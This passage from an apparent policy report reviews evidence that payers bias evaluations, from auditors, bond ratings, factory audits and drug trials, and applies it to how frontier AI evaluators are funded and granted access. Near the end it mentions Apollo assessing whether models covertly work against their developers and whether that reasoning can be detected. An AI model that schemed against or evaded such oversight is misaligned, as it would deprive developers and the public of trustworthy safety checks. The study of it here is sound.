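The German study also tested a remedy by having half the participants enter the evidence in a grid and mark whether each item fitted or contradicted each of three competing explanations. The grid made no significant difference to either result, so a sponsor should not assume that a structured method will keep its chosen evaluator impartial. The participants working for the defence found the case easier than those working for the court, who had received arguments from both sides. Whoever commissions an evaluation could cheaply copy the court's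 practice by having people who disagree brief the evaluator.

### Auditors and a fixed fee

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors at a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the rules did not settle how a company should present its accounts. They asked half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. Nine people withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

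The eight-point difference is modest, but the manipulation was also mild, since there was no real client and no auditor stood to lose an account. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from the collapsed Arthur Andersen. Their own valuations of the disputed items differed in the same direction. The paper reports that difference as not significant, but the test statistic it gives would normally be just significant, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.

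Two further experiments with members of the public tested whether money was the cause. Participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. Each agent privately estimated the company's value and could earn a bonus for coming close to the estimate of independent experts, which was $14 million. In the first experiment, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

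Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the result, and some the chance of future business, but the form of payment had no significant effect on their private estimates. With only 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment may have missed an effect, but it shows that a fixed fee can leave considerable bias in place. In the other experiment, every agent received a fixed fee and some never met their clients, yet the estimates differed by about $5 million.

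Two differences may explain why better incentives greatly improved the reports in Gujarat despite these findings. The Gujarat reforms also ended the factory's power to choose its auditor, so the auditor was no longer really working for the factory. And a pollution reading leaves less room for self-deception than an estimate of a company's value, because an auditor who reports a reading without taking a sample knows that the number is false.

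### Carrying the results over to AI

None of these experiments involved AI, and how well they apply depends on what the evaluator is measuring. The closest match to a pollution reading is a fixed set of tasks whose answers a computer can mark. A second team could recheck a sample of the results if it had the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget. The developer would have to keep that version available, much as the factories had to let the colleges in.

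The back-checkers would also need to know how much results vary by chance. Suppose an auditor reports that a model completed 40% of 200 hacking tasks. A second run might easily differ by five points, so a back-check result of 44% would be little reason to doubt the auditor, but 60% would need an explanation. In Gujarat the researchers could separate bias from noise by averaging over hundreds of factories. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so auditors will have to collect more evidence in each audit.

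Many important questions about AI cannot be checked by repeating an agreed measurement. Two competent evaluators may read the same record of a model's behaviour and disagree on whether it was trying to deceive its users, or interview the same staff and disagree on whether managers listen to the safety team. A second opinion is still useful, but the disagreement alone does not show who is wrong. Nobody can pay evaluators for accuracy when the right answer is unknown. The forensic results suggest that bias will also be greatest in these judgements.

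The forensic experiment suggests a way to look for bias without knowing the correct answer. Murrie and colleagues compared experts who had read the same files, so they didn't need to know how dangerous the offenders were. A regulator could likewise give the same records to evaluators hired by a developer and to others hired by its critics, and publish the difference in their ratings. To reduce the bias as well, it could send the records through an intermediary and not tell the evaluators who had commissioned the work. Hiding the commissioner would be practical for evaluators who review written records, but not for those who work inside the company.

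Random assignment is possible even where back-checks are not, but the Italian results give reason to worry about assessors' expertise. Few people can assess a frontier developer's internal systems, so a lottery that included unqualified firms could produce an impartial but useless report. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which is surely true of AI companies, but long assignments also encourage friendships between auditors and clients.

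The fall in pollution is the result least likely to carry over automatically to AI. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because an honest report could lead the regulator to cut off their electricity. The White House accord gives no regulator a comparable power over AI developers. The public could therefore learn more about the risks from better audits while a company has little reason to reduce them, unless its customers, insurers or investors act on the findings.

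## Surveys of evaluators and statistical comparisons of who paid

Few researchers can assign auditors at random, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. Most of the other evidence on how the payer matters comes from surveys of evaluators and from records of ratings, audits and trials that different parties paid for. This evidence is weaker than a good experiment, but it covers several countries and industries, and includes work that no researcher arranged.

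### How many evaluators report pressure

*You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association. It asked whether a key stakeholder had pressured them to misrepresent findings. About 37% replied, and Morris (2009) gives the number as 940 in a conference version of the paper. Of these, 42% had experienced such pressure, and 70% of that group had experienced it more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative, than the evaluator thought right.

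The 42% is a share of people, not of evaluations, so someone who met one difficult client in 50 projects counts the same as someone who meets such clients every year. The survey therefore shows that the experience is common over a career, but not how likely it is on any given project.

The low response rate adds uncertainty. If none of the people who did not respond had ever felt pressure, the true share would be about 16%, and if all of them had, it would be about 79%. Neither extreme is likely. Evaluators with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would make 42% too high, but those who had given in to a client may have preferred not to discuss it.

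Stakeholders who press evaluators to change their findings may not always see this as wrong. In nearly 40% of episodes, respondents believed the stakeholder knew that the request amounted to misrepresentation. In other cases, a manager convinced that a programme works may sincerely regard a lukewarm report as a mistake, much as the auditors described by Moore and colleagues believed in their clients' accounts.

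Respondents thought that pressure had led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. Morris and Clark conclude that evaluators handle most episodes reasonably well. But the 16% figure is probably too low, because it depends on evaluators recognising and admitting that a report was misleading. An evaluator who came to believe that the client's softer wording was fairer would not count the episode.

Respondents were least satisfied when somebody changed a report without their consent. A contract that gives the evaluator control of the final text would address this. Just under a third of those who had felt pressure thought something could have prevented it.

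### Who applies it

Pleger, Sager and colleagues (2017), in *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?*, compared surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the main source of pressure was the person who had commissioned the evaluation. This fits the incentive argument, since that person can offer or withhold the next contract. But commissioners also read the drafts and speak to evaluators more than most people do, so many of the comments would probably come from them whatever their motives.

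The Swiss results come from an anonymous survey of members of the Swiss Evaluation Society. Pleger and Sager (2016), in *‚Don’t tell me cause it hurts‘*, report that around half the respondents had experienced pressure, and that 90% of these had experienced it more than once. They also report that 60% had been asked to distort the content of their results. This figure must refer to the evaluators who had felt pressure, because only about half of all respondents had.

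Pressure was more common in summative evaluations, which judge a programme, than in formative ones, which aim to improve it. This is consistent with clients mostly fearing a bad verdict. It may therefore be safer for a sponsor to commission advice on improving a programme than a judgement on whether it should continue.

Using an online survey in Germany, Stockmann, Meyer and Schenke found in *Unabhängigkeit von Evaluationen* (2011) that attempts to influence evaluators were frequent but usually subtle. In certain policy areas, clients violated evaluators' independence and often got the change they wanted. Pleger and colleagues found that German evaluators seemed to face more pressure than those in the other countries but were no more likely to give in. They suggest that Germany's strong state tradition explains the pressure and professional principles explain the resistance, but this is a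 conjecture that four surveys cannot test.

The national figures are hard to compare. In *Prone to Pressure* (Social Science Space, 2016), Pleger and Sager acknowledge that "pressure" and "influence" are subjective terms, which evaluators and commissioners probably understand differently. They also note that researchers had mostly surveyed only the evaluators.

### At what stage it works

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from a survey of academics who evaluated policies for the British government. The LSE GV314 Group, staff and students on an undergraduate research course at the London School of Economics, reported the survey in *Evaluation under contract* (2014). They found these academics through published government research and university websites, emailed 357 of them and received 204 responses (57%). They looked at three stages of the work: designing the research, managing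 it and drafting the report.

Respondents complained most about the drafting stage. The group asked whether the commissioning organisation had requested "substantial" changes, defined as changes to the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. A third of respondents had received one or two such requests, and another 19% had received more. One researcher described a department that demanded a particular analysis four days before the deadline, disliked the result, and then emailed or telephoned four or five times a day to have it taken out. The researcher refused at first, but the analysis was eventually removed from the executive summary.

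Of the 89 people asked to make changes, 20% made them, 74% reached a compromise and 5% refused. Many said they had agreed to change the wording but not the substance.

The group then compared these experiences with whether respondents described their final report as broadly supportive of the policy.

| Stage and situation | Supportive reports | Number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Design: government set the research questions | 50% | 80 |
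| Design: government and researchers set them together | 57% | 44 |
| Design: researchers set them | 23% | 43 |
| Drafting: no substantial changes requested | 46% | 80 |
| Drafting: researchers reached a compromise | 52% | 58 |
| Drafting: researchers made the changes | 15% | 13 |
| Drafting: researchers refused | 50% | 4 |

The differences at the drafting stage could be due to chance. Researchers who made every change wrote the fewest supportive reports, probably because departments asked for most changes when a draft was critical. So these figures cannot show that the requests had no effect. A department might also turn a damning report into a mildly critical one, which the author would still describe as unsupportive. Measuring the effect of the requests would require comparing the drafts with the published versions.

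Day-to-day management seems to have mattered less. About 73% of respondents thought they had about the right amount of contact with officials, and 17% thought they had too much. Those who thought they had too much were, if anything, slightly less likely to write a supportive report.

The difference is much clearer at the design stage. About half the reports supported the policy when the government helped to set the research questions, compared with fewer than a quarter when researchers set them alone. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The group's respondents also described how a department could influence a result at this stage. One said officials had refused to let the team compare a government scheme with a realistic control group. Another said officials had replaced the whole sample of case studies, which made it more likely to include sympathetic participants.

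The difference may have causes other than pressure. A department may let researchers set the questions when it has little invested in a policy or already suspects that the policy is failing, and any evaluator would give such policies worse reports. Academics who insist on setting their own questions may also be more critical by temperament. If government control explained the whole difference, one might expect the figure for jointly written questions to fall between the other two. Instead, those questions produced slightly more supportive reports than questions the government wrote alone, though that small gap could be due to chance.

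Even so, the result supports the concern that a sponsor can largely decide an evaluation's outcome by setting the criteria. It also suggests that contracts should cover more than the right to publish, because evaluators who fully control their final text may still be answering questions that favor the sponsor.

The survey covered only academics, partly because nobody at a commercial firm had replied to early approaches, so it left out the evaluators who probably depend most on government contracts. Its analysis of 215 published reports did include other evaluators. Among the reports it could classify, 52% of those by academics were positive, compared with 58% of those by private consultants and 62% of those by the government's own researchers. This order matches the incentives, but the differences are small enough to be chance, and departments may give different work to different kinds of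 evaluator. The analysis also leaves out reports that departments never published.

The academics also had a reputation to protect, and the group acknowledges that they had an interest in appearing to resist pressure even if they did not.

Several respondents distinguished between officials who managed research and officials responsible for the policy. Research managers sometimes protected the evaluators from their colleagues. The group considers this one of the two main reasons pressure did not do more damage, the other being that academics harm their careers if they compromise their work. A sponsor that commissions its own evaluation can easily do the same by having someone other than the managers of the product or policy deal with the evaluator.

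### Pressure that improves a report

A client may have good reason to request a change, such as knowing that a table is wrong or that the evaluator has misunderstood how a programme works. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be as open to criticism as anyone else, though clients should never ask them to distort their findings.

*Betterment, undermining, support and distortion* (Pleger and Sager, 2018) classifies influence by whether it is constructive or destructive and whether it is explicit or implicit.

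| | Constructive | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Betterment: the client points out how to improve the evaluation | Distortion: the client asks the evaluator to cut an unwelcome result |
| Implicit | Support: the client shows general commitment to a good evaluation | Undermining: the client's proposed changes delay the evaluation |

The examples follow the questions that Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2023) used to measure each type in *Don't you forget about me*. They also explain that, to tell good influence from bad, an evaluator should ask whether the client is aware of exerting influence, whether the influence would lower the quality of the evaluation, and whether it would violate scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence.

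The test of scientific standards rightly carries the most weight. Awareness alone is a poor guide, because a client who corrects a false date knows they are doing so, while one who asks for a misleading summary may sincerely see nothing wrong with it. In practice, an evaluator could ask the client for evidence, such as attendance records that support changing an attendance figure. It would not be enough for the client to say that the figure looks bad.

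Schmidli and colleagues also surveyed clients. They emailed more than 55,000 addresses of possible American clients but obtained only 62 usable cases, and fewer than 30 people answered many of the questions. The results therefore cannot show how common any behaviour is, but they do show what some clients will admit. Of 27 clients, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase evaluative sentences, eight had asked for parts of a report to be left out, and seven had asked for a more positive presentation. The researchers count all these requests as destructive, though they accept that some can correct a factual error.

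Four of 18 clients had responded to an unsatisfactory evaluation by ruling out the evaluator for future work, or by telling the evaluator that they would. This is direct evidence, though from a tiny sample, that evaluators can lose work by displeasing a client. It does not show that honest criticism was the cause. Most of the dissatisfied clients complained about the evaluation's quality, and a sponsor ought to be able to drop an incompetent evaluator.

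None of the 32 American clients who answered the question could recall an evaluator accusing them of pressure, and only one of 39 Swiss clients could. Yet evaluators in both countries often report being pressured, so many apparently don't tell their clients. Logging each request for a change, with the client's reason and the evaluator's reply, would help both sides and let an outsider judge disputed cases. Some clients liked the idea of publishing their own statement alongside the report, which would let them disagree openly instead of bargaining over the wording.

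### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Surveys show what evaluators noticed and were willing to disclose, while records of their work can also reveal bias that nobody noticed. A change in who paid for bond ratings made an unusually good comparison possible.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and a rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower is to repay. A better rating usually lets the borrower, called the issuer, pay less interest. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, so for about four years the companies being rated paid Moody's but not S&P.

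*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings serve as a benchmark for anything that affected bonds generally, such as a recession.

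Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. The effect on each borrower was modest, but S&P rated many borrowers.

The comparison covers one switch by one agency, so any other change S&P made in 1974 could have produced the same pattern. However, S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The incentive argument predicts the largest bias for these bonds, whereas a general change in S&P's methods should have affected other bonds too.

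S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, too generous when issuers paid, or both, so the rise alone does not show that its new ratings were less accurate. Investors have interests too, and those seeking a higher return may not mind a harsh rating. Comparing S&P with Moody's cannot settle the question, because issuers paid Moody's throughout. That would require data on how often bonds with each rating later defaulted.

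Jiang and colleagues say their findings agree with two more recent studies that compared agencies' ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by home loans. Those ratings matter more to the present debate because they contributed to heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis. But the 1974 switch is the cleaner comparison because Jiang and colleagues could observe the same two agencies before and after one of them changed who paid it.

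### Factory audits

Clothing brands and other large buyers hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. Either the buyer or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009, using the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies.

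Auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the factory or an intermediary, such as its agent, paid, with the average falling from 6.5 to 5.9. The model compares each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between well-run and badly run factories cannot explain the result. It also controls for the auditors' training and experience, the number of auditors, and how many times the auditing company had audited the factory before.

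Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Good factories therefore could not simply choose to buy audits, which makes the result more informative than a comparison of factories that had volunteered. The factories also had less power than those in Gujarat, which hired their own auditors, and this may be part of the reason the payer's influence was small.

Short and colleagues did not assign the payer at random. The auditing company told them that buyers did not choose who paid based on a factory's violations or rate of improvement, but a buyer might still have asked a supplier to start paying at about the time its conditions improved. A factory that pays for an audit may also prepare for it more carefully. Nobody made a second measurement, so it is impossible to tell how many of the violations missing from the reports were still there.

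Other features of the audits mattered about as much as who paid. Teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and better-trained auditors also recorded more. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer, which offers some support for rotating individual auditors as well as firms. A regulator that changed only who pays would miss these cheaper ways to improve audits.

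The average also counts all violations equally, so an inadequate first-aid kit counts as much as a blocked exit. Short and colleagues recall that in 2012 a fire killed hundreds of people at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits, weeks after auditors had certified it under a respected standard. They do not attribute that failure to who paid, but it shows why reporting 0.6 fewer violations per audit could be trivial or disastrous, depending on which violations the auditors leave out.

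### Drug and device trials

Medicine has far more comparisons between payers than any other field discussed here. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) reviewed them in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

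Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, according to Medical Xpress (2017). If, for illustration, half of independent studies reported favourable results and half reached favourable conclusions, the shares for industry studies would be about 64% and 67%.

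Industry studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their results. In the six papers that examined this, such agreement was 0.83 times as common in industry studies as in others. The confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98, so this finding is less certain than the others. It does fit what the British academics said about drafting, where a sponsor may accept the numbers but dispute what they mean.

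Poor technique does not seem to explain the difference. Reviewers of medical research normally use a checklist for risk of bias, which covers matters such as whether researchers assigned patients at random. Lundh and colleagues conclude that these assessments cannot account for the industry's better results. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, told Medical Xpress that reviewers had no validated way to detect "subtle but systematic biases".

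A company can influence a trial without breaking any rule on the checklist. It might test its drug against a low dose of a competitor's drug, measure the outcome most likely to improve, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Like the government departments that wrote their own research questions, it can affect the result before anyone collects data.

The innocent explanation is that the sponsored products were better, because companies prefer to fund trials of products they expect to work, while public funders take on more doubtful questions. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of this kind can establish. But the review draws on so many comparisons that chance is not a plausible explanation.

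The review's searches ended in 2015. Lundh and colleagues also published a journal version based on the same searches, so it does not independently confirm the results. The review also does not isolate the effect of payment. A drug company that pays for a trial often designs it, supplies the product and holds the data too, so the figures reflect what happens when one sponsor has most of a commissioner's powers.

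### How large the influence is

In the surveys, evaluators say that commissioners are the main source of pressure and usually want more positive findings. The records show that findings are somewhat more positive when the party with an interest in the result pays. Both also show that an evaluator's honesty at the end of a project is not enough to prevent bias. The strongest result in the British survey concerns who set the questions, and the usual checks on method do not detect the bias in medical research.

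The surveys and the statistical comparisons differ on how well evaluators resist pressure from whoever pays them. Most evaluators in the surveys believe they gave up little of substance, but the comparisons show ratings, audits and trials all leaning towards the payer. Both findings can be true if much of the influence comes through choices made before the evaluator starts, or through judgements the evaluator believes to be fair, because the surveys would miss either kind of influence.

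A fifth of a rating category, 8% fewer violations and 27% more favourable results can't be put on a common scale, but all three are much less extreme than the false reporting in Gujarat. The most likely reason is that payment was only part of the problem in Gujarat, where the factories also chose their auditors and the regulator hardly used the reports. By contrast, S&P's customers could compare its ratings with Moody's, and the social auditors had to satisfy the brands even when a factory paid.

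Payment by itself therefore seems to bias results modestly, and it seems to do more harm when the payer also chooses the assessor or designs the test. This conclusion comes from comparing different industries, and none of these studies varied payment, choice of assessor and test design one at a time.

A small average effect can still hide a serious failure. A brand with a thousand suppliers could allow for an 8% shortfall in recorded violations when it compares them. Someone reading one report on one AI model can't make that correction, because the payer may have had no effect on the report or may have kept out the one finding that mattered.

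## How frontier AI evaluations are contracted and paid for

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that frontier AI developers and outside evaluators usually negotiated each contract separately and kept it confidential. Several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluation organisations, so they know such contracts first-hand, but their employers would also gain from the wider use of auditing that the paper recommends.

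Most evaluators could only send prompts to a model and read its answers, as any customer can. A handful tested models before release, and some government institutes also saw internal documents and models' written reasoning. Developers sometimes mentioned outside evaluators in their reports on new models without naming them, which made it hard to ask how they had worked. Evaluators mostly tested models and paid relatively little attention to a company's safeguards, management or safety culture. After an evaluation, developers often updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

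By the end of 2026, several evaluators had published their payment policies, and OpenAI had published some of its terms for outsiders working inside the company. Readers can now partly check which of a commissioner's powers the developer keeps.

### Three payment policies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part comes from advising the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

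METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. In one disclosure, quoted by NPR, METR wrote that free computing and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". It added that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. METR said it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and decides its own research methods. It weighs staff members' skills against their potential bias when assigning them.

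Apollo Research, which looks for deception and other covert misbehaviour in AI models, generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should become an established industry, and that evaluators deserve proper pay until a better way of funding them exists. Its fee never depends on the outcome. It refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation off the evaluation.

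SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies in every public report. Like Apollo, it rejects any payment that depends on the results.

| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the developer | None | Market price, as a general rule | Costs in some engagements, nothing in others |
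| Main financial safeguard | No donations from developers' employees | No fee that depends on the outcome, and no side grants or investments | No fee that depends on the results, and disclosure in each report |
| What a developer could still withdraw | Free tokens and access to models | Future contracts and access to models | Future access and, in some cases, cost funding |

A ban on outcome-based fees is necessary but does little about the main incentive, which is the value of future work or access. Under Apollo's policy, future fees remain part of that incentive. METR's policy removes those fees, but METR acknowledges that the tokens and access it receives are still an incentive.

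An evaluator that refuses developers' fees also has to find donors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* described philanthropic support in 2025 as unpredictable and too small for an industry of any size. But in August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This shows that a famous evaluator can operate without developers' money when the public is worried about AI, though a small specialist group may not be able to when there is less public concern.

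Organisations also disagree about whether to take money from developers' employees. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has accepted donations from staff at leading AI companies. Brundage describes these donors in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* as insiders who want more accountability. He may be right, but an employee who owns shares in a developer also benefits when its audit goes well. METR has a simpler rule, so it doesn't have to judge each donor's motives.

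Anthropic is paying for Accenture's embedded evaluators itself, but says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR. This gives it a conflict of interest like that of financial auditors who sold consulting to their audit clients.

### Evaluators paid by governments

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, so they do not need developers as customers. Brundage and colleagues report that both institutes found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Some of their tests were also deeper than those most private evaluators could run.

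Public funding does not give an institute the right to access developers' models. Participation was voluntary when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and a developer that felt badly treated could be slower to share its next model. The institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but they answer to a government, which may want to attract AI companies or avoid embarrassing an ally.

Governments and private evaluators depend on each other too. UK AISI is among METR's funders. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor made an agreement with the company Scale AI to test models. According to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, such third-party testing saves governments the time and expense of building their own facilities. Scale AI was advertising its own service, but building those facilities does take time and money.

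Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that no single institution should have too much power over AI oversight. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't settle who should pay the private auditors.

### How access creates pressure

An evaluator that takes no fees from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or being threatened with legal action. Some researchers have therefore called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish evaluators who act in good faith.

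In an early statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, for which companies had provided some non-public access and computing credits. It wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access, but had none at the time. By November 2026 it had an agreement with OpenAI, but this covers particular assessments and gives METR no general right to inspect the company.

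Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether an evaluator would stop getting work after an unfavourable report. Neither cites a case where an evaluator changed a finding for this reason. METR's disclosure is better evidence that the incentive exists, since an evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating its conflicts of interest, but it doesn't show how often the incentive affects a report.

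Access can also change a result without affecting the evaluator's honesty. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI gave AI agents simulated computer networks to attack. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with only the smaller budget would have underestimated what the model could do. A developer that supplies free tokens therefore gives the evaluator a benefit and also influences how much capability the test can detect.

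NPR found that SecureBio agreed to a five-day window to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then received only four business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Evaluators short of time will probably drop the tests that take longest to set up, which may be the ones the developer has not already run.

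### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum conditions. Their network, the AI Evaluator Forum, released AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations, at its public launch, as planned in Transluce's announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Several organisations have adopted the standard voluntarily. SecureBio, which helped write it, has explained how it applies each part.

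**Access and resources.** SecureBio asks for versions of a model as close as possible to the one the public will use, with the same tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. SecureBio then tells readers which versions it tested and whether its access was sufficient. AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had a fifth of that time for Astra. It reported the shortfall, in line with the standard, so that readers could discount the result, but the rule did not get it any more time.

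AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules, as SecureBio applies them, allow a developer to pay for an evaluation if the payment does not depend on the findings and the evaluator discloses it. The developer may not control the evaluator's organisation, finances or research. SecureBio also discloses other relevant conflicts. These rules are compatible with all three payment policies above, so even when an evaluator follows AEF-1, readers still need to check who paid.

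The evaluator decides the methods, interprets the evidence and writes the public report. This control helps protect against the pressure over drafts that British academics described, but it helps less against decisions the developer makes before testing starts, such as which model version to provide.

Under AEF-1, evaluators disclose enough about their tests, tools, settings and results for readers to interpret them. SecureBio goes further. Where it considers public disclosure appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that readers don't have to rely on the developer's selection of findings, and it publishes corrections if it finds mistakes or changes its mind.

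SecureBio shows the developer its report in advance so that the developer can identify confidential business information. SecureBio removes protected intellectual property and anything that might help someone cause biological harm, and says whether these redactions affect its conclusions. The developer has no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. If a fact is both a trade secret and embarrassing to the developer, readers would have to rely mainly on SecureBio's note that something important is missing.

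Evaluators adopt AEF-1, but developers control most of what it covers, so a developer that finds its conditions inconvenient can invite an evaluator that has not adopted them. But Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. If the best-known ones all insisted on the same minimum conditions, a developer would find it hard to hire a credible substitute.

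### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI set out four areas that it wants outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to challenge its assumptions and identify risks it has missed. OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

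On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols on scope, secure on-site work, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. There is no separate protocol on payment.

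OpenAI chose the organisations. In many cases it also approves the individual members of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so the article may be somewhat hostile, but approving individuals gives the company real power. OpenAI needs to keep out people who pose a security risk, but it could use the same procedure to exclude a persistent critic. Outsiders would have trouble telling the difference unless the company had to give reasons.

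The agreements divide control over the questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plan for Apollo, which will assess four claims:

1. Training did not encourage the models to work covertly against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

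METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR will set its own priorities within that run.

These are important questions, and METR's freedom to choose its own searches and experiments is valuable. But OpenAI still agreed the scope, and acknowledged that this first phase is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. In the survey of British academics, reports on jointly set questions were no more critical. This finding may not apply to AI, but it is a reason to ask who excluded the other questions.

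OpenAI offers assessors access to some of the resources its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and saved versions of models from different stages of training. In Apollo's case, however, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, and it decides which employees Apollo may interview.

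Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list, even if the employee contacts Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to interview other people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships as the industry learns what works.

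Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. These terms are close to those in AEF-1.

The rule on employees' statements is more restrictive. Apollo can publish what it learns in a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a planned test to meet a deadline. If the test records don't prove this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish what she said, but it can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

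This requirement protects the company from rumour, and an assessor should check employees' claims anyway. But employees' accounts may be the only evidence for some of the most important facts about a company, such as whether managers discourage bad news. Even if ten interviewees agreed, Apollo would still need OpenAI's confirmation unless their agreement counted as independent proof.

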